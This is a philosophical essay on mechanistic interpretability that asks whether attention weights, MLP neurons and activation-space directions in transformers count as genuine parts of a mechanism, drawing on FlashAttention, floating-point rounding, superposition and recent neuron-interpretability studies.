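Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of how large its entries are, and attention needs exponentials and division. Interpretability researchers generally take this arithmetic as given. They ask why a neuron's activation is 1.5 without asking how the computer multiplied 0.5 by 2.

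Mechanistic explanations of neural networks bottom out at a level that suits the field's interests, as they do in biology. Normalization is itself made of additions, multiplications, a square root and a division. In a digital chip, each multiplication is carried out by many logic gates, which are circuits that combine ones and zeros. Piccinini treats logic gates as the lowest level of digital computation. Kuokkanen (2022) explains in *No computation without implementation?* that this is because a single transistor doesn't compute anything, although a gate may consist of transistors. One can take the gate apart further, but the explanation is then about electronics. The lowest level for the network is therefore some way above the lowest level for the computer. The hardware and its software determine everything in between, including where to keep each number, which circuit performs each multiplication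 and when.

Weights are hard to classify as either vehicles or parts of the machinery. On the chip, weights and activations are both numbers fetched from memory, and a multiplying circuit treats them alike. In the network, weights seem to belong to the rule, since they stay fixed while the network runs. But Garavaglia and Giunti describe attention heads as systems in which the output of one component can set the weights of another, so a number computed from the prompt serves as a weight. A number's classification therefore depends on the role it plays at a given step.

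### An attention weight that the chip never computes

An attention head scores the positions in a text and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, which set how much it draws from each position. The full table of weights is the attention pattern, which researchers often display and interpret. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns for every head, though nearly half the entries are zero because no information flows from later tokens to earlier ones. Moving such tables in and out of memory is slow, so FlashAttention, a method Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing them.

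For one position, with scores s₁ to sₙ and transformed vectors v₁ to vₙ to draw from, the head's output is

(e^s₁ · v₁ + … + e^sₙ · vₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

The attention weight on position *j* is e^sⱼ divided by the whole bottom line. FlashAttention goes through the positions in blocks, keeping a running total for the top line and another for the bottom, and discards each block's scores once it has used them. (It also rescales the totals as it goes, to keep the exponentials from growing too large.)

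Suppose there are three positions, the exponentials are 1, 3 and 4, and the vectors are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. After a first block of two positions, the weighted sum is 70 and the sum of the exponentials is 4. The last position raises these to 190 and 8, so the output is 190/8 = 23.75. The textbook method gets the same answer from the weights 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. But FlashAttention never computes the weight 3/8, because it processes and discards the second position before the sum of the exponentials is complete. A researcher who wants to see the attention pattern has to compute it separately or run a slower program.

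So if the attention pattern is a vehicle, it belongs to one way of computing the head's output and does not occur in every run of the model. If the parts of a mechanism must be states that the system actually goes through, then the two programs are different mechanisms with the same input and output.

The pattern may still describe something real. If v₂ rises by 8, the output rises by 3 under either program, as a weight of 3/8 implies. The weight correctly describes how much the head draws from that position, much as a flow rate describes a river without being an object in the water. The weight therefore looks more like a measure of an activity than a part.

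### When the order of addition changes the answer

Chips store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1.

A transformer adds up thousands of terms to compute a single dot product, and its software chooses an order that is fast on the chip it runs on. The order can also depend on how many other prompts the chip is handling at the time. Changing the order usually changes the sum only slightly, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then be different.

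*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes networks as deterministic functions and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible. This is true of the network as a mathematical object, and of a machine whose software fixes every detail of the arithmetic, but not of every deployed model, even when the weights and prompt stay the same.

The computation does not depend on its physical medium, because the rounding rule and the order of additions can both be written down without naming any material. A machine made of dominoes that followed them would produce the same digits. However, the vehicles are usually described as real numbers that obey the ordinary laws of addition, and that description is wrong.

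Whether rounding is an error is harder to settle, because it depends on what the rule is. If the rule is the textbook equation, nearly every run miscomputes slightly. If the rule also includes the number format and the order of operations, a run with different rounding has followed a different rule. Engineers seem to intend a looser rule than either, which counts any result close enough to the equation's as correct. Piccinini's account can accept such a rule, but someone has to specify the tolerance.

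### Is a role enough to identify a part?

If parts can be computational, they are identified by what they do with their vehicles, and several philosophers doubt that explanations using such parts are still mechanistic. Haimovici (2013), in *A problem for the mechanistic account of computation*, poses a dilemma, which Fuentes summarizes. Mechanistic explanations are supposed to describe structure. A computational explanation that omits the structure is only a sketch of a mechanism, and one that includes it no longer applies to machines made of other materials.

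Piccinini answers that a mechanistic explanation needs only the details relevant at its own level. For a computation, the relevant structural detail is that the medium can vary in enough independent ways. According to Fuentes, Dimitri Coelho Mollo thinks this requirement is too weak to count as mechanistic. In Coelho Mollo's view, function determines which computation a system performs, and mechanistic explanation shows how a particular machine carries it out. He seems right that Piccinini's requirement is weak, because calling something a processor already implies that it is built in some way that lets it process.

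A second problem is that the same device can seem to perform two computations. For example, a gate might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage stands for "true", but OR if low voltage does. Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir, conclude that a device performs no definite computation until its states represent something. Joe Dewhurst replies that the pattern of voltages already fixes the computation, and that AND and OR are labels added later. Taken strictly, this would mean that a gate running on different voltages performs a different computation, so computation would lose its medium independence. Counting two voltages as the same state when the device responds to them in the same way avoids this problem.

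The same applies to neurons. If we double the made-up neuron's input weights and constant and halve its output vector, its activation is 3 instead of 1.5, but it still adds (0, 3, −1.5) to the stream. The value of an activation therefore means little without the neuron's output vector.

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that Piccinini's definition of computation is too broad. A cylinder lock maps the pattern of heights on a key to one of two states, open or shut. It responds to the heights regardless of the metal, and its function is to open for the right pattern. The definition therefore counts a lock as computing, and a lawn sprinkler too. Both could be excluded by requiring that someone has defined the rule without mentioning any material, as computer scientists do for abstract machines. But this would also exclude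 brains, which come with no such definitions and which Piccinini wants to include. Maley concludes that an account of computation needs representation.

This dilemma doesn't arise for a transformer's arithmetic, because engineers specified it before any chip ran it. But nobody specified a rule that takes a city to its state. If Claude 3.5 Haiku follows one, researchers inferred it from experiments, as neuroscientists would have to, and the inference is open to Maley's objection that such rules are too easy to find. A multiplication and a "Texas" step may both be computational, but the evidence for the multiplication is much stronger.

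### One hierarchy or two

A computational part must also be a part *of* something. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir point out in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences* that levels in a mechanism are related as parts to wholes. Computers have such levels, since registers consist of logic gates. Implementation is a different relation, since a voltage between 0 and 5 may implement the digit 0 without being a part of it. So taking apart whatever implements a computation is not the same as taking apart the computation.

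Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider two ways to fit computational and physical properties together. Both kinds might occur at each level of a single hierarchy, or each kind might have its own hierarchy, with a mapping from one to the other. They test both options against research on how animals learn from rewards. In one experiment they cite, stimulating neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, biased the subjects' choices. The experimenters already had a causal result, yet they explained it by saying that the stimulation mimicked a change in the value assigned to an action, which is a variable in a learning algorithm. This is hard to understand if the algorithm is merely an incomplete description of the neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir still think their example, which is only one case, is compatible with either arrangement.

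Kuokkanen defends the single hierarchy against some of their objections but sees a deeper problem. If we take a full description of a transistor circuit and remove every detail that doesn't matter to the computation, we get a sparser description of the circuit that is still about voltages rather than 1s and 0s.

Fuentes rejects the choice between one hierarchy and two. His example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. A diagram of its transistors is enough to work out the arrangement of logic gates, but the gates alone don't show whether the machine uses transistors or vacuum tubes. Fuentes takes the arrangement of gates to be a "higher-order" mechanism, whose parts are general components that many kinds of machine share. This would allow a mechanism to have computational parts. However, the list of components depends on the formalism. The same digital computation can be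 broken down into logic gates or into the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell updates by a fixed rule. Interpretability researchers haven't settled on a formalism, so this account doesn't determine whether a neural network's computational parts are neurons, directions or dictionary features.

Fuentes also distinguishes a mechanism from a list of steps. We can divide cooking a meal into stages, but if the whole cook carries out every stage, the stages don't reveal any of the cook's parts. A chip that runs a transformer resembles the cook, because it uses the same circuits for layer after layer. But in the network as specified, each neuron makes only its own contribution. We can therefore explain the network mechanistically in terms of its neurons and still learn little about the parts of the chip.

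That favours two hierarchies for transformers, and so does the way researchers work. In patching, they replace numbers, not voltages, and they expect the same result on another make of chip, apart from rounding differences. Parts in the two hierarchies do not always correspond closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers requires a genuine implementation to have separate physical components that correspond to those of the computation. Memory locations could fill this role for many activations, if one location may serve different neurons at different times, but under FlashAttention no physical component fills it for an attention weight.

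### Must the parts be "real, physical entities"?

Philosophers have mostly applied mechanism to neural networks before settling these questions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking down what they do, locating the functions and experimenting on them. They want to find the structure that emerges in training, not the architecture that programmers chose. For them, a component can be anything that serves a specific function in the system, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons.

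One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of things and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain. This explanation identifies parts and what they respond to, and describing the chip would not improve it. But serving a function is a weak requirement for being a part, since Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron also meets it if passing the signal on counts as a function.

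*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* has an "ontic" condition that is harder to meet, which requires real, physical entities. But the paper also counts networks among "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". Taken literally, these claims would together rule out every explanation in terms of neurons or features.

The conflict is probably less serious than it looks. The ontic condition is meant to exclude convenient idealizations that may correspond to nothing in the model, and an explanation can avoid those without mentioning silicon. The paper itself measures faithfulness by whether the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations, which is a comparison between numbers. One could also keep the word "physical" by following Piccinini, for whom an abstract description is still about a concrete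 machine but omits details. The neuron would then be a feature of the running computer under a very selective description. But Kuokkanen's objection applies here, because omitting details from a description of voltages may never produce a description of activations. It would be simpler to require that the parts be real and drop the requirement that they be physical.

Garavaglia and Giunti go further from the physical than Piccinini does. They treat an attention head as an "abstract system type", defined by how its components are connected, including which outputs set the weights of other components. Terms such as "multiplicative" and "Softmax" (the standard function that turns scores into attention weights) name roles in this arrangement that may be filled by something other than the usual mathematical functions. They suggest that groups of pyramidal columns, local circuits of cells in the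 brain's language regions, could in principle form an attention head that works by different mathematics. They say it is an open question whether the brain contains anything organized this way.

Medium independence lets the material vary while the rule stays the same, but if an attention head is defined only by its organization, the rule may vary too. Such a head is hard to look for in a brain, because a mismatch between the brain's signals and a transformer's numbers would not be evidence against it. The evidence would have to come from the connections, particularly from whether activity in one group of cells changes how another group transmits its signals.

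## Is a neuron a working part?

Neurons are natural candidates for computational parts in a transformer. The architecture fixes how many there are, each has its own input weights and output vector, and researchers can switch any one of them off. Neurons also meet Woodward's modularity condition, because researchers can edit one neuron's weights without changing how any other neuron responds to its inputs. But a part can be easy to separate and still not help explain the whole, as in Craver's example of dicing a system into cubes. A working part also needs an operation that researchers can match to it. For several years most interpretability researchers thought that few neurons had such an operation, and in late 2026 some of them changed their minds.

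### Why the nonlinearity singles out neurons

A vector's coordinates depend on the coordinate system, and in most of a transformer the choice of system makes no difference. Suppose an engineer replaced every vector x in the residual stream with Rx, for some rotation R, and adjusted every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it accordingly. Leaving normalization aside, the model would give the same output for every prompt. So we have no more reason to count the stream's 500th number as a part than to count some mixture of the 500th and the 501st.

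The hidden layer of an MLP is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's number separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of 3 and −1, and the nonlinearity turns negative numbers into zero. The result is (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the nonlinearity doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The neurons are therefore the axes of what researchers call a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out.

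The privileged basis makes variables more likely to line up with neurons during training. If one neuron carried two unrelated variables, the first could push the neuron's sum below zero and erase information about the second. Training might still mix variables if doing so barely increases the loss. The privileged basis makes a neuron a real unit of the computation, but does not guarantee that the neuron does anything a person could describe.

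Most of the language models in the recent dispute have gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream, a gate *g* and a second reading *u*. The activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero when *g* is well below zero and close to *g* when it is well above. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is active, while *u* can make the activation positive or negative. A positive activation adds some amount of the output vector w to the stream, and a negative one adds some amount of −w. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. The multiplication also happens neuron by neuron, so the basis is still privileged.

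### The unit for cat faces and car fronts

The most famous evidence against treating neurons as working parts is a unit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that in 2023 Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

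*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) mentions three other complaints: explanations of a neuron changed with the set of texts used to produce them, representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recall of a single fact seemed to be spread over many neurons.

The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network that runs out of neurons would represent unrelated variables with the same neuron because they seldom interfere. Many different groupings would work about equally well, so we could learn almost nothing about what a neuron is for from the variables that share it. If that is right, a neuron resembles Franklin-Hall's quarter of a nerve cell, because the operations that explain the behaviour don't correspond to it. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping to find units that correspond to those operations.

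### A second look at the evidence

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread these cases. He now interprets the cat-and-car unit as detecting a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarizing an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. But storage is useful only if something retrieves what is stored, and Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Checking what happens downstream is a good way to settle what a part does, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds cars and dogs similar.

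Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Superposition also suggests that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron, because they have fewer neurons. Cammarata compared versions that differed 300-fold in size and found that the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of cars, where a larger network had several for specific cars.

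Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, many of them with minor offshoots related to it. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The offshoots often come from a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have thought the combination was arbitrary.

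Cammarata says the exact number, given as 90%, depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Most pairs of things are related somehow, so a person who has already seen what activates a neuron can usually think of a link. The "diy" case is more convincing than most because the order in which the responses appeared during training supports the link. The V-shape explanation is also easy to test by showing the network Vs without cats or cars.

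Counting by poles also raises the figure, because a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two clean poles even if the two jobs are unrelated.

Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

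Potts's complaint fits the essay better than the experiments that followed. Hilton's complaint is compatible with Cammarata's figure, because the two percentages measure different things. For example, someone could know what 90% of a radio's components do and still not know how the radio works.

### What is left when the weak activations go

In November 2026, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata reported the experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

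For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. On any one token, then, a small minority of the expert neurons account for most of what the experts contribute to the prediction.

That doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, since a different 320 may be active on the next token and the same neuron may do something else there. To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues looked at the circuits it takes part in:

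1. Trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation in a given context.
2. Trace how later neurons use its output. Together with the first step, this gives a subcircuit for that context.
3. Group similar subcircuits. Each group is a "mode" of the neuron.

Passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in them. Most neurons turned out to have only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

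They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each one. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles whatever the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the simulated values undid 73% of the ablation damage that could have been undone. New text written from the descriptions could also make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

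All of this works best for strong activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are more precise there too. The choice of texts also matters. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and for puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may miss what the neuron does in such cases, and people want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

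### More neurons in bigger models

The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within that limit.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three dense families, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite to about 6 in Qwen3.

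The study also casts doubt on the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. They had left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule to about 18%. If all active neurons can be removed on equal terms, the model needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, which suggests that much of the selectivity comes from how the router sorts tokens. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

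This is a pseudonymous group's first post on the forum, published at the end of November 2026, and few people have had time to check it. But the models are open, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the measurement, and the result isn't surprising. The title's claim is more doubtful, because the study measures sparsity, and inneratom-ai says that a test of Cammarata's 90% is still to come.

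A rising count of active neurons doesn't make them any less parts, just as an elephant's cells are no less parts because it has more of them than a mouse. It does make a complete explanation longer, and one that covered the 286,000 neurons active for a single token would be very long. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter. The circuit that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, though in a different model and by a different method. They also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so using features instead of neurons may not have made circuits smaller.

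### One neuron and two Johns

Researchers had usually described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellows programme, use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look at what a neuron adds to the stream. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a computation's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which researchers use to translate a vector at that layer into tokens. Its readings can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions add noise that corrupts the average, and describe a version that discards much of this noise.

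The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name John, and a researcher who saw only these two prompts might reasonably have filed it under polysemantic. But the neuron does the same thing in both:

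1. The stream opens the neuron's gate.
2. The second reading, *u*, is negative, so the activation is negative.
3. The neuron adds a multiple of −w to the stream.
4. The J-lens translates −w as "John".

(The minus sign means nothing in itself. Reversing the signs of w and of the weights that compute *u* would leave the model's behaviour the same.)

The architecture guarantees part of this consistency. A neuron has only one output vector, so anyone who counts its activities by what it adds will find at most two, however many kinds of text activate it. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the vector stands for one recognizable thing. It could raise "John" and "photosynthesis" together. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. As with Cammarata's poles, a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated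 one when negative would not be included in this figure, because it never adds both at once.

The finding matches the expectation in Linsefors (2026), *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, which rests mostly on theory. Linsefors thinks that models pack extra variables into the residual stream, where they need compression more, but that doing the same in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Linsefors's one empirical reason is that a method for breaking up a model's weights found fewer live components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

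Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This comes close to Glennan's old requirement that a part can be taken out and studied in another setting, although they moved only the neuron's output, not the neuron itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons' output vectors for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change how a model behaves. These vectors worked about as well as ones from trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The difference between steering and detection makes sense if a neuron's output is more coherent than the inputs that activate it.

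### Several activities, one part

A sodium channel in a nerve cell opens when the voltage changes, whether light, sound or pressure started the signal. It still counts as one part with one job. Different triggers can set off the same activity, as seems to happen with the "John" neuron.

A part can also engage in several distinct activities. Mitochondria extract energy from food, and they also release a protein that helps to start apoptosis. These activities involve different partners and belong to the mechanisms of different phenomena, but mitochondria are still parts of the cell. Likewise, a neuron with two unrelated modes is still a part, although it is harder to study because knowing that it fired doesn't reveal which of its activities took place.

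The two ways of counting activities can give different results. If different earlier neurons drive the "John" neuron in the two prompts, and different later neurons use what it adds, Tigges and colleagues might assign it two modes where Shone and Dunlap see one contribution. Philosophers distinguish activities partly by their participants, which favours counting modes. On either count, the neuron is one entity. Its poles aren't separate entities, because they share one set of weights and changing the output vector of one changes the other's.

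A neuron would not count as a working part if it had no identifiable role in any circuit, and only directions or clusters of neurons did anything worth describing. Tigges and colleagues name this as one possible result that would have counted against neurons, but most neurons in the model they tested did have an identifiable role.

Even so, a neuron can be well described without being a component of the mechanism for a given behaviour. A physiologist might predict exactly when the membrane in Franklin-Hall's example will vibrate, even though the vibration contributes nothing to neurotransmitter release. Likewise, the "John" neuron is easy to describe but may have no role in how Llama completes the Dallas prompt. Researchers would have to intervene on it during that prompt to find out. A small rise in average loss also doesn't show which neurons a particular behaviour needs, because a behaviour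 that appears in one text in ten thousand could disappear without changing the average much.

Recall of facts is a harder case. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. Craver's test might exclude every one of these neurons if applied to them one at a time, since changing any single neuron may leave the answer as it was, but it would include them as a group. Cammarata, too, regards how much combinations of neurons matter as an open question. A group adds to the stream the sum of its members' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, and that sum usually doesn't point in the same direction as any of those vectors.

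## Is a direction in activation space a thing, a property or a state?

Because such sums matter, many researchers describe models in terms of directions in activation space instead of neurons, and look for directions that later components respond to. They call these directions features, but they also use that word for several other things.

### Four things called "Texas"

In the Dallas example, "the Texas feature" could mean a text's property of being about Texas, a line in activation space, an item in the dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues trained, or a node in the graph they drew for one prompt. Formal definitions differ too. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the possible inputs. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal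 inference in interpretability, uses "feature" for any subspace of activation space, such as a line or a plane, whether or not it means anything.

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, separates these senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is what carries that content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams finds researchers switching between the two within a single paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses "feature" for things in the world, such as the colour red, but sometimes for neurons or directions.

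The property of the text is content, and the other three senses concern the vehicle. A direction picks out a variable, whose value is how far the residual stream lies along that direction at one position in one run. Piccinini counts both the variable and its value as vehicles. A dictionary item is the researchers' estimate of such a variable. The next section covers whether another training run would give the same estimate. A node in the Dallas graph belongs to the researchers' model of the mechanism and stands for one or more values in a single run.

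A commenter on Williams's post thought a different ambiguity was easier to miss. Some researchers identify features by the statistics of the activations, and others by their effect on the rest of the computation. Activations may vary a lot along a direction without affecting any later component, so the two methods can give different results.

### Three variables in two dimensions

The idea that models encode variables along lines is called the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims: every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the state of a model is a sum of a few such representations at a time. In symbols,

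x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

where x is the activation vector, each vᵢ is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each fᵢ is the value of a variable for the current input, usually zero. With superposition, *n* is larger than the number of dimensions.

A plane is enough to show how this could work. Take three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

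The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2. To read a variable, take the dot product of x with its arrow, then apply a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. If only variable 1 is active, with strength 1, then x = v₁ and the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is the right answer. If variables 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then x is (1/2, √3/2) and the ReLU gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identifies the active variables but halves their strengths.

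| Active variables, each at strength 1 | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two variables active, the readings still identify the right pair but halve their strengths. Doubling every reading would correct this but make the reading too large when only one variable is active. With all three active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the variables are rarely active together.

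In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of around ±1/64, so variables interfere with each other far less than they would in two dimensions.

The three readings in the plane always add up to zero before the ReLU, so changing one of them means changing at least one other. This makes it harder to treat the three directions as three separate things.

### Steering a ship north

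One can still argue that a direction is an entity. Training fixes the weights that write along the "Texas" direction and the weights that read it, so the direction persists from one forward pass to the next. Researchers can also use it to steer a model, as they do with neurons' output vectors.

But steering changes how far the stream lies along the direction, not the direction itself, just as turning a ship north doesn't move north. Changing the direction would require editing the weights that write and read it, and those weights belong to neurons, attention heads and other components. A direction also doesn't seem to do anything. Neurons add to the stream and heads copy from it, but it is hard to name the activity that Machamer, Darden and Craver would require of the "Texas" direction.

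Glennan's criteria don't help much either. A researcher can copy the vector out of the model, which seems to pass the old removal test, but what the vector does depends on the weights that read it. Maiorca (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that separately trained networks use incompatible coordinates, although the angles between related concepts tend to be similar. The same numbers would therefore usually mean something else in another network. Glennan's later account also requires parts to have a particular location, which a direction lacks. Nor is a direction a passive part in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense, because a neuron alters the stream's value, not the direction.

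It makes more sense to treat a direction as a property, or more exactly as a way the stream's vector can vary. An ion's charge helps explain what the ion does without being another object alongside it. Treating directions as properties also makes superposition less puzzling. Two numbers specify a rectangle, but it has a length, a width, an area, a perimeter and a diagonal, and changing any one of these changes at least one other. A stream of 4,096 numbers can likewise have far more than 4,096 properties, as long as they aren't all independent.

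All three accounts allow for properties. Glennan's change-relating generalizations are the closest match, because researchers who patch a value along a direction measure how changing one property affects another.

This classification has two problems. First, a property has to be a property of something, here the stream at some position, and it is debatable whether the stream is a part, partly because its axes are arbitrary, as a later section explains. Second, an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" in a circuit diagram then connects two properties and omits the heads and neurons that produce the second in response to the first. Machamer and colleagues would say that such a diagram leaves out the activity.

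The stream has a value along every direction in its space, so it also has many properties, and most of them matter as little as the colour of a calculator's wires. A direction is relevant to a mechanism only if some later component responds differently depending on the stream's value along it. Researchers have to intervene to find this out, and it is easy to overstate the evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation makes the model refuse, researchers have learned that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

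A third option is to focus on a state, such as the stream lying far along the "Texas" direction at one position in one run. States have definite times, causes and effects, and patching works by replacing them. They fit best with the account of Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who compare representations to the substrates and products of chemical reactions. For Machamer and colleagues, "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" leaves out the activities that produce each change, as "closed, then open" does. For Glennan, taking on a value would be something that happens to the stream, not an activity. A state also belongs to a single run, so we need the direction to say that states in two different runs are both "Texas" states.

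A direction can be classified as a property and an activation along it as a state. In a nerve cell, the membrane is an entity, the voltage across it is a property, and being at −70 millivolts is a state. A direction is like the voltage, and a particular activation along it is like being at −70 millivolts. If that is right, Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of features to cells is misleading, at least for features understood as directions, because a cell is an entity that does things and a direction is a property of one.

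### The days of the week in a circle

The linear representation hypothesis assumes that each of a model's variables is a single number, like a voltage. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith questioned a strong version of this idea, in which every mechanism in a model breaks down into "atoms", directions that each have a specific function. A mechanism that was hard to express in these terms would count against this version, and Smith gave the work of Engels and colleagues as an example.

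Engels and colleagues looked for variables that need two or more dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into independent variables or into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, as two independent variables that a researcher happened to study together. Dog breeds might split in the second way, with each breed on its own line and only one active at a time.

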